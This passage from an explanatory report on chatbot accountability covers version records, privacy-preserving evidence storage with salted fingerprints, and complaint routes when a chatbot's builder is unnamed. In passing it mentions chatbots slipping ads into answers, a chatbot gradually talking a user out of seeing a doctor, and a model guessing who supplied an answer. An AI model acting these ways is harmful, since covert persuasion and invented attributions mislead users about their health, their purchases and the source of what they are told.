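Version records are harder to get because an outside team can change its software without telling the platform, so the contract should require the team to attach a version number to every reply. The developer of the base model should also promise to keep retired versions available for testing. Otherwise, a routine upgrade could make a harmful answer impossible to reproduce.

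### The privacy objection

A privacy design like Apple's avoids creating these records. A question about warfarin reveals a medical condition. Once a company stores the question, an intruder could steal it, an employee could read it, or a court could order its disclosure. Many people would not know the company had kept it. Major and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of voice assistants did not realise that companies kept their recordings permanently, or that they themselves could review and delete them.

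Companies can reduce the danger by separating the two kinds of record. A list of which software versions ran on which dates contains nothing about users, so companies could keep it for the ten years during which an EU claim can normally arise. They could delete each conversation after, say, 30 days, unless a user reports an answer in it or a legal claim requires them to keep it. Thirty days would have been long enough for Nadia, whose bleeding began within a week, but not for someone whose chatbot gradually talked them out of seeing a doctor.

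Another approach is to keep the conversation and the version numbers on the user's phone. The platform would store only a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anyone changed a word, the code would no longer match. The phone should add a secret random number to the text before calculating the code, because otherwise someone could guess a short question and check whether its code matched. After an injury, the user could hand over the conversation, and the platform could confirm it was genuine.

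This fits a strict privacy policy better than a central archive does, but the evidence disappears if the user loses the phone or deletes the conversation. The platform also couldn't search for other people who received the same bad answer, so it would have to rely on tests and users' reports.

### Complaining about an unnamed builder

A user who doesn't know who built the chatbot can complain only to the platform, so the platform has to accept complaints about software it did not write. When a user says "report that answer", the platform should save the record, issue a case number and alert the outside team, without requiring anything more from the user. If the platform wants to keep the team's name secret, it can give the user a code for the team instead. It should also tell the user the outcome of the complaint.

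People will probably complain inside the conversation if they can. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied chatbots that slipped ads into their answers. More participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop than clicked the disclosure link. An assistant should be able to answer "Who told me that?" from the routing record, because a language model may guess.

Showing a developer's name is not enough if nobody has checked it. During the research for *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Amazon let the team publish skills under almost all the brand names they tried, such as Samsung and Microsoft, one of the researchers told Cybersecurity Ventures. Seymour and colleagues found that Alexa users had little information beyond such a name and links to the developer's policies. Users could leave a review or send feedback to Amazon, but a review affected only one skill, and they had no effective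 way to see what else the same developer had made. Even researchers' reports could fail, as with "Praise Me", the skill that was still breaking the rules two years later.

A complaint can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the complaints process. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes how Robert Brown received an offer from a home warranty company's chatbot. Utah's consumer protection agency invites reports from people deceived by chatbots, but it did not investigate Brown's case. After a KSL reporter contacted the company, it told Brown it would honour the offer, and he got his cheque. The company never replied to KSL, so KSL could not establish whether anyone had corrected the chatbot.
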